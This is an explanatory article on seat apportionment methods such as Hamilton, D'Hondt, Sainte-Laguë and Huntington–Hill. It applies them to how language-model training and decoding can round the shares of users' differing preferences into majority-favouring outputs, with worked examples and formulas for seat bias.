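# Seat apportionment and majority bias in the outputs of language models

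## What do seats in a parliament have to do with model outputs?

Apportionment is the division of a fixed number of indivisible seats among states or parties in proportion to their populations or votes. The exact shares are almost never whole numbers, so every electoral law needs a rounding rule, and the choice of rule affects whether large or small groups gain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pose a similar problem. People disagree about what a good answer is, and different percentages of them favor different answers, but a model gives one reply at a time. The percentages are therefore rounded to whole replies, even when nobody has chosen a rule for doing so.

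### Shares, seats and quotas

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Perspective*, apportioning the House of Representatives requires the population of each state, the number of seats and a method of calculation. Each state must receive a whole number of seats. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022) use New York as an example in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*. At the 2020 census, the state had 20,215,751 of the country's 331,108,434 inhabitants, or 6.105 per cent. Its proportional share of the 435 seats was therefore 26.56. It received 26, one fewer than before.

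Dividing a parliament's seats among parties is the same problem, with votes in place of inhabitants. In Germany, according to the Federal Returning Officer, a party's seats in the Bundestag depend on its share of the "second votes", which go to party lists. Parties below 5 per cent are excluded unless their candidates come first in at least three constituencies. A standard procedure, the Sainte-Laguë method, then converts the remaining parties' shares into whole seats.

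Three quantities describe all such cases. The *share* p_i is the fraction of a population that belongs to group i or, for a model, the fraction that holds view i or prefers answer i. The *number of outputs* h is the number of parliamentary seats or model answers to divide. The *quota* q_i is the exact entitlement of group i, h times p_i. For New York, the share is 0.06105 and h is 435, so the quota is 26.56, but the state can only receive a whole number of seats.

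### How a model comes to give one answer rather than another

A language model continues a text, called the *prompt*, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, then adds one token to the text. *Sampling* means drawing that token at random according to the probabilities. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the simplest alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most models sample, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

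The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. The distribution over all possible replies to a prompt is the model's *policy*. For a multiple-choice question, the policy consists of one probability for each option.

Developers train the policy in several stages, and the most important here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow questions. They then collect human judgements about which replies are better and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply a single score. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its replies score well. A penalty usually keeps the new policy close to the *reference model* from which it started, and the KL weight (β) sets the penalty's strength.

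RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also lists supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Apportionment does not arise for these checkable tasks, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on how many people like it. RLHF deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, where people differ without anyone being mistaken.

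### A question with four answers

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55 per cent of respondents want a higher minimum wage (A), 20 per cent wider access to education and job training (B), 15 per cent a universal basic income (C), and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs (D).

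Suppose a model has to name one option. With h = 1 the quotas equal the shares, 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and each has to become either 0 or 1. Replying A leaves out the 45 per cent of people surveyed who prefer another option, while any other reply leaves out at least 80 per cent. A is therefore a defensible choice for a single reply, although it cannot reflect the survey. Slocum and colleagues object to the policy behind the reply. A model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on A fails to represent the range of views, and since people use such models as a source of information, it may reinforce the dominant view at the expense of the others.

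### Four places where shares become whole outputs

Whether the 45 per cent have a complaint depends on what one counts as an output. There are four natural candidates, and choosing among them fixes h. With the shares from the survey and some plausible values of h, the quotas are:

| Where the rounding happens | One output is | h | Quotas of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply to one user | the reply | 1 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
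| Many replies to the same prompt | the reply one user gets | 1,000 | 550, 200, 150, 100 |
| Decisions across many prompts | the response chosen for one prompt | 12 | 6.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 |
| A slate shown together | one statement on the list | 5 | 2.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 |

When a model gives one reply to one user, there is a single indivisible output, so one group gets it and the rest get nothing. If the rule is deterministic and never puts a smaller group ahead of a larger one, the output goes to the largest group, whether that group has 55 per cent or 28 and however the rule treats fractions. The refinements of apportionment theory make a difference only when there is more than one output to allocate (h > 1) or when the rule uses a lottery.

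If a thousand people ask the model the same question, the quotas are whole numbers, so every group can receive its full quota. A policy with probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 gives each group its quota on average, with some variation from chance. A policy that puts 0.99 on A produces about 990 replies in favour of A and leaves about ten for three groups whose quotas add up to 450. Scarcity doesn't justify this shortfall, because probabilities, unlike seats, can be fractions, and nothing forces a developer to round them before the model replies.

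Training can nevertheless do the rounding before any reply is sampled. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of almost equal size that prefer opposite answers. RLHF without the penalty produces a policy that always selects the slightly larger group's answer, so a tiny shift in group sizes can switch the policy completely to the other answer. A thousand replies from such a policy would all give the same answer. Greedy decoding has the same effect on a one-letter answer, even when the policy itself matches the survey exactly, because it always picks the most probable letter, which is A.

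Training involves choices on many prompts, so a group that loses on one could in principle win on another. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) describes a case in which half the annotators always rank the most concise response first, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Over twelve prompts, the groups' quotas, or proportional shares, are 6, 4 and 2. If developers select the response with the most first places each time, the first group gets its choice on all twelve prompts and the other two on none.

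The winners don't even have to be a majority. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) gives the example of friends who vote every week on a restaurant. A third of them always want the same pizzeria, and the others hate pizza but never agree on an alternative, so everyone eats pizza. Each vote looks reasonable on its own, and the unfairness only shows over the sequence of votes.

A *slate* is a fixed number of answers or statements that together represent a population and are all shown to one reader. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) start from the idea that x per cent of the slate should represent x per cent of the people. They give an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one of whom holds the opposite. They consider a slate with one statement of equal length for each side highly misleading, even though it covers both opinions, because a reader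 would think the group was evenly split. Their stronger requirement gives nine tenths of the available length to the majority opinion.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, apply similar reasoning to a system that simulates the views of a few members of a population before it composes an answer. With ten places on the slate, a group can claim one place for each tenth of the population it contains. The supporters of B could claim two places. Those of C, with 15 per cent, could claim one, and no group would be entitled to the remaining half place.

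### Who connected the two fields

In *Diversity by Proportionality*, Dang and Croft (2012) compared search results to seats in a parliament. They treated each position in a list of results as a seat, each possible meaning of the query as a party, and the popularity of that meaning as its votes. If 90 per cent of the documents about "java" concern the programming language and 10 per cent the island, a representative list of ten results has one about the island. They filled the positions using an adaptation of the Sainte-Laguë method of allocating seats. It scored higher on standard measures of diversity than the best existing technique, even though that technique aimed to avoid repetition and theirs did not.

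Dominik Peters, who studies voting rules at the French research organisation CNRS, made the general proposal for language models in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He suggested three uses for rules that track, over a sequence of decisions, who has already had their way.

One use of proportional voting is to merge several models. Each model would vote on the next token, for instance by approving every token above some threshold probability, and a proportional rule would pick the winner. A committee could give each member a model with instructions to press that member's views, and let the models draft a compromise document together. Peters notes that a model with little weight may be outvoted in the middle of a sentence and never produce a coherent passage. A model that has lost many rounds may also stop favoring its view, because each model reads the text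 so far and that view would now look out of place. Voting on whole sentences would avoid the broken passages, but two models rarely write the same sentence, so there would be little agreement. Peters also concedes that majority rule might well do better where the aim is factual accuracy rather than representation.

Proportional rules could also be used in RLHF, where annotators often disagree. A survey that Peters quotes puts their rates of agreement, with one another or with researchers, between 63 and 77 per cent. One proposed remedy was to combine several annotators' rankings on each prompt before fitting the reward model. Peters points out that the majority still decides every prompt if each is treated separately. If 60 per cent of annotators dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them, every combined ranking will favour responses without them. A proportional rule applied to the same annotators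 across prompts would favour emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts. Developers would need data that record who made each judgement, and they would have to check that the proportions survive reward-model fitting and reinforcement learning. Annotators' choices also mix taste with judgements of quality, and a minority that prefers a wrong answer has no obvious claim to a proportional share.

Peters's remaining use is virtual democracy, in which preference models trained on people's past judgements vote on their behalf because there are too many decisions for people to make themselves. This is the only one of the three uses for which Peters had experimental evidence. With Nikhil Chandak and Shashwat Goel, Peters had trained such models on moral judgements about self-driving cars in a crash. Proportional rules produced decisions that took several perspectives into account, while rules that add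 up points for each place in a ranking produced majoritarian ones. A single model trained on everyone's answers together was also more majoritarian. Peters calls the evidence preliminary, but the single-model finding matters for RLHF, which usually fits one reward model to pooled comparisons.

### Where the comparison is loose

A German second vote goes to one party list, but a person can hold several views at once. Someone who prefers a higher minimum wage may also welcome job training, and may side with quite different people on the next question. Dang and Croft met this problem with documents that fit several meanings of a query. An extra document on one meaning may take nothing away from the others in a list of results, whereas an extra seat for one party in a parliament is always a loss for another. They therefore replaced the usual index of disproportionality with one that penalises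 only shortfalls and irrelevant documents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that the opinions of a whole population are a weighted average of its groups' opinions only if every person belongs to exactly one group.

Answers can also blend views, which a seat cannot do. A model asked about inequality may recommend both a higher minimum wage and job training, and it is unclear whether A, B, both or neither should count that reply as theirs. The model may instead set out all four positions in one reply. Wu and Bodhwani call the aim of covering the supported viewpoints Overton pluralism, and distinguish it from distributional pluralism, the aim of matching how often people hold each view. Quotas are the target only in distributional pluralism. A reply that covers four positions is in effect a small slate, so the bound for h = 1 no longer applies,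 but the writer, human or machine, then has to decide how much room each position gets.

Finally, the designer of a slate can choose its length, h. Germany's amended electoral law sets the Bundestag at 630 members in principle, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Bundestag elections*, and the parties must accept the fractions that result. Boehmer and colleagues suggest fitting the number of statements to the reader's attention, since more statements capture finer differences but take more effort to read. Their own method replaces the fixed number with a limit on total words. The length can determine whether quotas need rounding. In the survey on inequality, a slate of twenty gives whole quotas of 11, 4, 3 and 2, while a slate of ten gives 5.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. With ten, one place is left after each group receives the whole part of its quota, and the largest group and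 the group of 15 per cent have the same remaining fraction, 0.5.

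## How do apportionment methods turn shares into whole numbers?

Rounding each quota separately rarely gives the right total. *Congressional Apportionment* (Buchanan and Zhen, 2026) reports that, with the 2020 census figures, rounding every state's quota down would fill only 410 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, while rounding every quota up would require 460. Apportionment methods differ in how they correct the total. Hamilton's method keeps the quotas and assigns the remaining seats separately, whereas divisor methods rescale all the shares until the rounded numbers add up to the right total.

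In the earlier example of the survey on income inequality, groups A to D have shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. Their quotas are 2.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for four outputs (h = 4), and 3.85, 1.4, 1.05 and 0.7 for seven. An allocation such as (2,1,1,0) gives the number of outputs, or seats, for A, B, C and D in that order.

### Hamilton's method

Each group first receives the whole part of its quota. The remaining seats then go, one each, to the groups with the largest fractional remainders. With h = 4, the whole parts are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the two remaining seats go to B (remainder 0.8) and C (0.6), giving (2,1,1,0). With h = 7, the whole parts are 3, 1, 1 and 0, and the two remaining seats go to A (0.85) and D (0.7), giving (4,1,1,1).

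Alexander Hamilton proposed this method for the first apportionment of the House. Congress passed a bill based on it in 1792, but George Washington rejected the bill in the first presidential veto. Germans call the method Hare–Niemeyer, and the Bundestag used it from 1987 until 2008, when it switched to Sainte-Laguë (Niemeyer and Niemeyer, 2015, *Apportionment Methods*).

### One common divisor

A divisor method divides every group's share by the same number, the divisor, and rounds the results to whole numbers of seats. The natural starting divisor is the total divided by h, the number of seats. With h = 7 that is 100/7, or 14.29 percentage points per seat, and dividing each share by it gives the quotas. If the rounded numbers add up to fewer than seven, the divisor has to be smaller, and if they add up to more, it has to be larger. Divisor methods differ only in how they round.

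D'Hondt's method always rounds down, so its rounding point c is 1. With a divisor of 14.29, the four groups get 3, 1, 1 and 0 seats, two too few. With a divisor of 10.5, the quotients are 5.24, 1.90, 1.43 and 0.95, which round down to the correct total, (5,1,1,0). Lowering the divisor multiplies every quotient by the same factor, so A's rises by 1.39 and D's by only 0.25. A's quotient passes both 4 and 5, so A gains both missing seats, and D still gets none because its quotient is just below 1.

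Americans call this Jefferson's method because Congress adopted Thomas Jefferson's calculation after the veto. Jefferson fixed the number of people per seat at 30,000, and this determined the size of the House. Victor d'Hondt, a Belgian, devised the method independently in 1878. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, count more than 40 countries that use it.

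Adams's method always rounds up (c = 0), so the number of points per seat usually has to rise. At 19 points per seat, the quotients are 2.89, 1.05, 0.79 and 0.53, and the result is (3,2,1,1). B gets a second seat because its quotient is slightly above 1. John Quincy Adams suggested the method in 1832, when critics complained that Jefferson's method favoured large states. Japan has since adopted it for its House of Representatives, according to *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (Kawane, Nagano and Izunaga, 2026).

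Sainte-Laguë's method rounds each quotient to the nearest whole number (c = 1/2). In the example, the starting divisor of 14.29 already works, since 3.85, 1.4, 1.05 and 0.7 round to (4,1,1,1). Daniel Webster proposed the method in the same year as Adams's method, and the French mathematician André Sainte-Laguë described it again in 1910.

The Huntington–Hill method, which the United States has used since the 1940s, has a rounding point that changes with the size of the number. It rounds a quota between k and k + 1 up if the quota is at least their geometric mean, √(k(k+1)). The rounding point between 1 and 2 is 1.414, so B's quota of 1.4 is just too small for a second seat. The rounding point between 0 and 1 is 0, so every group with any share receives a seat before any group receives two. The result is again (4,1,1,1). Joseph Hill, a statistician at the Census Bureau, proposed the method,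 and Edward Huntington of Harvard analysed it.

### A ranked list of quotients

Most of these calculations are easier if seats are assigned one at a time, which avoids searching for the share each seat should represent. Each group's share is divided by k + c, where k is the number of seats it already holds, and the group with the largest quotient gets the next seat. D'Hondt therefore divides by 1, 2, 3 and so on, Sainte-Laguë by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, and Adams by 0, 1, 2. Electoral laws usually state Sainte-Laguë's divisors as 1, 3, 5, which halves every quotient and leaves the order unchanged. Huntington–Hill instead divides by √(k(k+1)), or 0, 1.41, 2.45, 3.46.

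Division by zero needs a convention. Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025), in *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, treat such a quotient as larger than any ordinary number and rank groups without a seat by size. For the first seven seats the quotients are then:

| Seat | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Huntington–Hill | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 55.0 | A 110.0 | A ∞ | A ∞ |
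| 2 | A 27.5 | B 40.0 | B ∞ | B ∞ |
| 3 | B 20.0 | A 36.7 | C ∞ | C ∞ |
| 4 | A 18.3 | C 30.0 | D ∞ | D ∞ |
| 5 | C 15.0 | A 22.0 | A 38.9 | A 55.0 |
| 6 | A 13.8 | D 20.0 | A 22.5 | A 27.5 |
| 7 | A 11.0 | A 15.7 | A 15.9 | B 20.0 |
| Next in line | B and D 10.0 | B 13.3 | B 14.1 | A 18.3 |

The ranked list and the common divisor always give the same allocation. Under D'Hondt, a group earns its third seat when its share divided by the common divisor is at least 3, which is the same as its share divided by 3 being at least the common divisor. A given divisor therefore awards one seat for each quotient at or above it, and lowering it adds seats in the order of the list. Any divisor above the next quotient in line, up to and including the last quotient to win a seat, gives the same result. For D'Hondt with seven seats, that is any number above 10 and up to 11, such as the 10.5 used above. Kawane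 and colleagues prove the equivalence for every divisor method.

The values on either side of the cut-off can be very close. Buchanan and Zhen show that with 89 more inhabitants in 2020, New York would have gained a 27th seat and Minnesota would have lost its eighth. New York's population divided by √(26 × 27) is 762,994, while Minnesota's divided by √(7 × 8) is 762,998. With the same census figures, Hamilton's and Sainte-Laguë's methods would have given New York 27 seats, and D'Hondt's would have given it 28.

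The first four rows of the table also give the result for h = 4:

| Method | First divisors | h = 4 | h = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt (Jefferson) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (3,1,0,0) | (5,1,1,0) |
| Sainte-Laguë (Webster) | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | (2,1,1,0) | (4,1,1,1) |
| Hamilton | none | (2,1,1,0) | (4,1,1,1) |
| Huntington–Hill | 0, 1.41, 2.45, 3.46 | (1,1,1,1) | (4,1,1,1) |
| Adams | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1,1) | (3,2,1,1) |

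With four outputs, the group of 55 per cent gets three, two or one of them, depending on the method. The methods also disagree about the slate of ten, where A and C both had a remainder of 0.5 and one place was left. D'Hondt gives that place to A, while Huntington–Hill and Adams give it to C. Hamilton's and Sainte-Laguë's methods produce an exact tie, which can only be settled by drawing lots or applying a further rule.

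Jones and colleagues prove that Adams's method gives one seat to each group, in order of size, and then follows D'Hondt's sequence from the beginning. In the table, Adams's seats five to seven go to A, A and B, as do D'Hondt's first three. Parties in Northern Ireland also use D'Hondt's order to choose most of their ministries.

Hamilton's and Sainte-Laguë's methods agree throughout the earlier example, but they can give different results. Brill and colleagues divide ten seats among parties with 6, 7, 39 and 48 per cent of the vote. D'Hondt gives (0,0,4,6), Hamilton (0,1,4,5) and Sainte-Laguë (1,1,4,4). The quotas are 0.6, 0.7, 3.9 and 4.8, and rounding each to the nearest whole number would take eleven seats. Sainte-Laguë divides the vote shares by a larger number until one party loses a seat. The largest party loses it because its quotient is the first to fall below a rounding point, in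 this case 4.5. Hamilton keeps the original quotas, gives each party the whole-number part, and assigns the remaining seats to the parties with the largest remainders. The smallest party has the smallest remainder, so it gets no seat.

A single seat can decide who governs. After the German election of 1970, the governing coalition held 265 seats in the Bundestag (237 and 28) and the opposition held 253. Niemeyer and Niemeyer describe a committee of 33 on which D'Hondt's method gave the opposition 17 places and the coalition partners 15 and 1, so the opposition had a majority it lacked in parliament. Hamilton's method gives the opposition 16 places and the coalition partners 15 and 2. Horst Niemeyer suggested this method in a letter to the Bundestag, which adopted it.

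### Each method minimises a different error

How to measure rounding error is a choice, and each of the five methods minimizes a different measure.

D'Hondt's method minimises the largest ratio of seats to votes, which belongs to the most over-represented group. If a group with vote share p_i holds k seats, its next seat raises its ratio to (k + 1)/p_i. This new ratio is smallest for the group with the largest D'Hondt quotient, p_i/(k + 1), so that group gets the seat. Adams's method instead minimises the largest ratio of votes to seats, which belongs to the most under-represented group.

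The Sainte-Laguë measure is a chi-squared error, which statisticians use to compare observed counts with expected ones. If s_i is the number of seats group i receives, the error is the sum over all groups of (s_i − q_i)²/q_i. Giving group i one more seat when it already has k changes the sum by (2k + 1)/q_i − 2. That change is smallest for the group with the largest q_i/(2k + 1), which is the group at the top of Sainte-Laguë's list with the divisors 1, 3, 5.

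The same reasoning gives seat-by-seat rules for many other error measures. Niemeyer and Niemeyer prove that it works whenever the total error is a sum with one term per group, and each further seat for a group adds at least as much error as the one before. Geiger and Böcherer (2016), in *Greedy Algorithms for Optimal Distribution Approximation*, compare the problem to picking a fixed number of jobs from several queues so that their total time is as short as possible. If the jobs in each queue get longer towards the back, always taking the shortest job at the front of any queue gives the shortest total time.

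With h = 7, the three allocations that the methods produce have these errors:

| Error | Method that minimises it | (5,1,1,0) | (4,1,1,1) | (3,2,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of seats to quota | D'Hondt | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Sum of (s − q)²/q | Sainte-Laguë | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Sum of the gaps between s and q | Hamilton | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Sum of (q − s)²/s | Huntington–Hill | infinite | 0.26 | 0.51 |
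| Largest ratio of quota to seats | Adams | infinite | 1.40 | 1.28 |

D'Hondt's allocation is the best in the first row, although it leaves a tenth of the population with no seats. Its measure depends only on the group with the most seats for its size, so a group with none doesn't add to it. The measures behind Huntington–Hill and Adams are infinite whenever a group has no seats, so both methods give every group at least one when there are enough seats.

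Niemeyer and Niemeyer consider Hamilton's method the best, partly because it simultaneously minimises the sum of the gaps, the sum of their squares or any higher power, and the largest single gap. But these measures all count a half-seat gap equally for a group entitled to fifty seats and a group entitled to one. Chi-squared divides by the quota, so the same gap weighs more for a small group. Hamilton's method also gives strange results when h or the shares change, which a separate section covers.

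### Rounding a probability distribution

Engineers face the same problem when a device can store probabilities only as fractions with a fixed denominator. With a denominator of 4, rounding the survey's shares to quarters is the same as dividing four seats. Engineers often measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that the KL weight β multiplies in RLHF. The divergence of a distribution u from a distribution v is the sum of u_i log(u_i/v_i). It is zero when the two are equal, and swapping u and v generally changes it, so there are two ways to measure the KL error from rounding.

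Böcherer and Geiger (2013), in *Optimal Quantization for Distribution Synthesis*, measure rounding error by KL divergence, with the seats, u, as the first argument and the shares as the second. The rounding that minimizes this error assigns seats in order from a ranked list. Agnew, in *Optimal Congressional Apportionment*, puts its rounding points at 0.37 between 0 and 1, 1.47 between 1 and 2, and close to halfway after that. The rule is thus almost the same as Sainte-Laguë's, except that a first seat is easier to win. Agnew explains that the two are similar because chi-squared, which Sainte-Laguë minimizes, approximates twice this KL error and is accurate when seats and quotas are close.

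For the slate of five, the quotas are 2.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and Hamilton all produce (3,1,1,0), which leaves out D, while the KL rule produces (2,1,1,1). The KL error is 0.110 without D and 0.069 with D, but the chi-squared error is lower without D (0.61) than with D (0.79). A developer who switched between these two standard losses would therefore add or remove the view of a tenth of the population, possibly without thinking about seats.

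Putting the shares first and the seats second makes the error infinite if any group with a positive share gets no seats, so every such group gets at least one as long as h is at least the number of groups. With h = 4, this version gives (1,1,1,1), while the version with the seats first gives (2,1,1,0). Geiger and Böcherer recommend putting the shares first for Bayesian networks, which are models built from tables of probabilities, because the rounding then never creates a zero. Earlier researchers had rounded some of the probabilities to zero, found that the networks classified badly, and replaced the zeros with small numbers afterwards.

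The effect on small groups depends on the version and on how the population is divided. Geiger and Böcherer point out that when there are exactly as many seats as groups, the strict version gives every group an equal share, even if one group is very large. The version with the seats first can instead favour the large group. Böcherer and Geiger give an example with two seats, one group with 40 per cent, and many groups with less than 10 per cent each. Hamilton's method gives one seat to the large group and one to a small group, whereas the KL rule gives both to the large group. They also test a distribution with a long tail of rare outcomes, where Hamilton's method keeps about twice as many outcomes above zero as the KL rule.

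Agnew prefers the KL error that puts the seats first, because statistical tests compare observed outcomes with expectations, and seats resemble the outcomes. Agnew admits that seats are not random outcomes, so the argument is only suggestive. Charman (2017), in *The Census and the Second Law*, derives an entropy rule by considering how seats are shared among citizens. Suppose somebody picks a seat at random and then a random inhabitant of the state that holds it. On this view, the best apportionment makes every inhabitant as close to equally likely to be picked as whole seats allow. This leads to the same KL error, with the seats first. Economists use the same formula, called the Theil index, to measure income inequality.

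The choice of method matters little for a large parliament. Agnew compared Sainte-Laguë, Huntington–Hill and the two KL rules on American censuses from 1920 to 2000, always with 435 seats. All four gave identical results in 1930 and 2000. In 1990 they disagreed about one seat, which Sainte-Laguë gave to Massachusetts and the other three gave to Oklahoma. The choice matters far more for a slate of five statements, because each seat is a fifth of the whole.

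These rules belong to a continuous family. Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck (2008) matched each measure of inequality in a large class, the generalised entropies, with exactly one divisor method. *A divisor apportionment method based on the Kolm–Atkinson social welfare function* (Wada, 2012) places D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and the American method in the same family. Changing the measure changes both the relative weight given to groups with too many seats and groups with too few, and the points at which shares are rounded up or down, so choosing a loss function for whole outputs amounts to choosing a rounding rule.

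### When the quotas are already whole

Niemeyer and Niemeyer require any good method to be *exact*, meaning that if every quota is a whole number, the method returns those quotas unchanged. Hamilton's method is exact because whole quotas leave no seats to assign after its first step.

The divisor methods above are exact too. With the starting divisor, the total divided by h, every quotient equals its quota. Because the quotas are whole numbers, rounding down, up or to the nearest number leaves them unchanged, and they already add up to h. Any other divisor that fills exactly h seats gives the same result. A lower divisor raises every quotient, so no group can lose a seat, and with the total fixed, none can gain one. A higher divisor lowers every quotient, so no group can gain a seat, and therefore none can lose one.

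Not every list of divisors has this property. The Imperiali method, which Niemeyer and Niemeyer include in their survey, divides by 2, 3, 4 and so on. With twenty outputs, the quotas in the example are already whole numbers (11, 4, 3 and 2), and D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë, Huntington–Hill, Adams and Hamilton all return them unchanged. Imperiali returns (13, 4, 2, 1), so A gains two seats while C and D lose one each.

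With a thousand replies, the survey's quotas are whole numbers, so by exactness all five methods give A 550 replies, even D'Hondt's, which favours A most. None of them can produce, from the survey's shares, the 990 replies that the lopsided policy described earlier gives A.

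## Which methods favour large groups, and by how much?

In the survey on income inequality, with groups of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the quotas are all whole numbers only when the number of outputs is a multiple of 20. Otherwise the methods have to round, and some repeatedly favour the same groups. *Seat bias* is the average difference between the number of seats a group of a given size receives and its quota.

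### From Adams to D'Hondt

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young compared divisor methods in pairs. In their definition, which Jones and colleagues restate, one method favours large groups relative to another if switching to it never takes seats from a larger group while giving seats to a smaller one. Among methods with a constant rounding point c, a higher c favours large groups in this sense. Adams's method (c = 0) favours small groups most, D'Hondt's (c = 1) favours large groups most, and Sainte-Laguë's (c = 1/2) lies between them. Huntington–Hill falls between Adams and Sainte-Laguë because its rounding points start at 0 and approach the halfway mark without reaching it.

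The reason lies in the ranked list of quotients. Suppose a larger group i holds s_i seats and a smaller group j holds s_j. Group i gets the next seat ahead of j if p_i/(s_i + c) is greater than p_j/(s_j + c), which is the same as

p_i·s_j − p_j·s_i + c(p_i − p_j) > 0.

Since p_i is greater than p_j, raising c can only help the larger group. In the survey, A's second seat comes before D's first once c exceeds 2/9. The thresholds for A's third, fourth and fifth seats are 4/9, 6/9 and 8/9. D therefore gets its first seat after A has one seat under Adams, three under Sainte-Laguë and five under D'Hondt.

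### The average gain or loss in seats

This ordering gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods*, calculated. Janson kept the groups' shares fixed, drew the number of seats at random from 1 up to some maximum, and let the maximum grow without limit. For a divisor method with rounding point c and m groups, the average seat bias of group i approaches

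(c − 1/2)(m·p_i − 1).

Janson also gives an informal explanation. Suppose the fractional part f of a group's quotient is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If f is below c, the group loses f in rounding, and if f is above c, it gains 1 − f. The average loss is c²/2 − (1 − c)²/2, which equals c − 1/2. Together, the m groups lose m(c − 1/2) seats on average, but the total is fixed, so the common divisor has to fall until all seats are assigned. A lower divisor raises each quotient in proportion to the group's share. Group i therefore gets back p_i·m(c − 1/2) seats, and subtracting its loss of c − 1/2 gives the formula.

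Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki (2018), in *Pot and Ladle*, compare D'Hondt's method to a shared meal. Every party puts half a seat into a common pot, then ladles out a fraction of the pot equal to its share of the vote. In the survey, the four groups put in two seats in total. A takes out 1.1, B 0.4, C 0.3 and D 0.2, so A gains 0.6 of a seat, while B, C and D lose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Method | A (55%) | B (20%) | C (15%) | D (10%) |
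|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Droop | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamilton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adams | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

Droop's method works like Hamilton's, but calculates the quotas as if there were one more seat. Janson explains this as running Hamilton's method with h + 1 seats and then taking one back. Hamilton's method has no bias towards groups of any size, so the extra seat gives group i an average of p_i more seats. If every group is equally likely to lose the seat that is taken back, each loses 1/m on average, and the bias is p_i − 1/m. D'Hondt's bias is m/2 times as large, or twice as large with four groups.

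The general proof assumes that the shares have no simple arithmetical relation, but in the survey B is exactly twice the size of D. Janson proves separately that the formula still holds exactly for D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë on average over a full cycle of seat numbers, here 1 to 20. It also holds for Adams once there are enough seats for every group. The figures for Droop are only approximate. A count over the same twenty seat numbers gives +0.34 for A and −0.11 for each of the others. Simple ratios can also make the formula fail for other rounding points. For example, with two groups of two thirds and one third, every divisor method with c strictly between 0 and 1 is unbiased.

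Under D'Hondt, a group gains if its share is above the average share, 1/m for m groups, and loses if it is below, so B, with a fifth of the population, loses slightly when there are four groups. A very small group loses about half a seat regardless of the number of groups, but a large group gains more as that number rises. A group with half the population gains nothing on average against one rival, but gains an average of two seats when there are ten groups. This average gain does not depend on how the rest of the population is divided among the other groups.

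### A few seats at most

The formula doesn't contain h, so the average bias in seats doesn't change as the number of outputs grows. Janson also proves bounds that hold for every h. Under D'Hondt, a group never falls short of its quota by more than 1 − p_i seats or exceeds it by more than (m − 1)p_i. D is therefore never more than 0.9 seats below its quota, and A is never more than 1.65 seats above its quota.

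As a fraction of all h outputs, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/h. A's average gain of 0.6 of a seat is about 6 percentage points with around 10 outputs, 0.6 of a point with around 100, and 0.06 of a point with around 1,000.

D'Hondt's method can favour large parties more when a country applies it to many small districts instead of one large one. Flis and colleagues extended the formula to multiple districts by adding up the gains and losses across them. In 2015 Poland divided 460 seats among 41 districts. Law and Justice, the largest party, had 45 per cent of the vote among the parties in contention and won 235 seats, 28 more than its proportional share. The smallest of the five national parties had 6 per cent and won 16 seats, 12 fewer than its proportional share. The Netherlands fills all 150 seats of its lower house from a single national district. In 2017 its largest party won 33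 seats, compared with a proportional share of 32.4.

The extended formula gives 233 and 14 seats for the two Polish parties and 33 for the Dutch one. Flis and colleagues compared its estimates with 66 party results from eight countries, using one election in each. For 56 of them, the error was within 1 per cent of the parliament's total seats. They warn that the single-district version becomes accurate only slowly as seats are added, and that the usual district size of 3 to 30 seats may be too small. A slate of five statements is at the lower end of that range.

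Allocating each slate separately can shut out a small group, just as allocating seats district by district can. D'Hondt's method, applied to the survey's shares, leaves D out of a slate of five. If a model shows that slate to each of a thousand users, D's supporters get none of the 5,000 statements, although their quota is 500. If the developer instead allocated all 5,000 together and then spread them over the users, D's supporters would get exactly 500.

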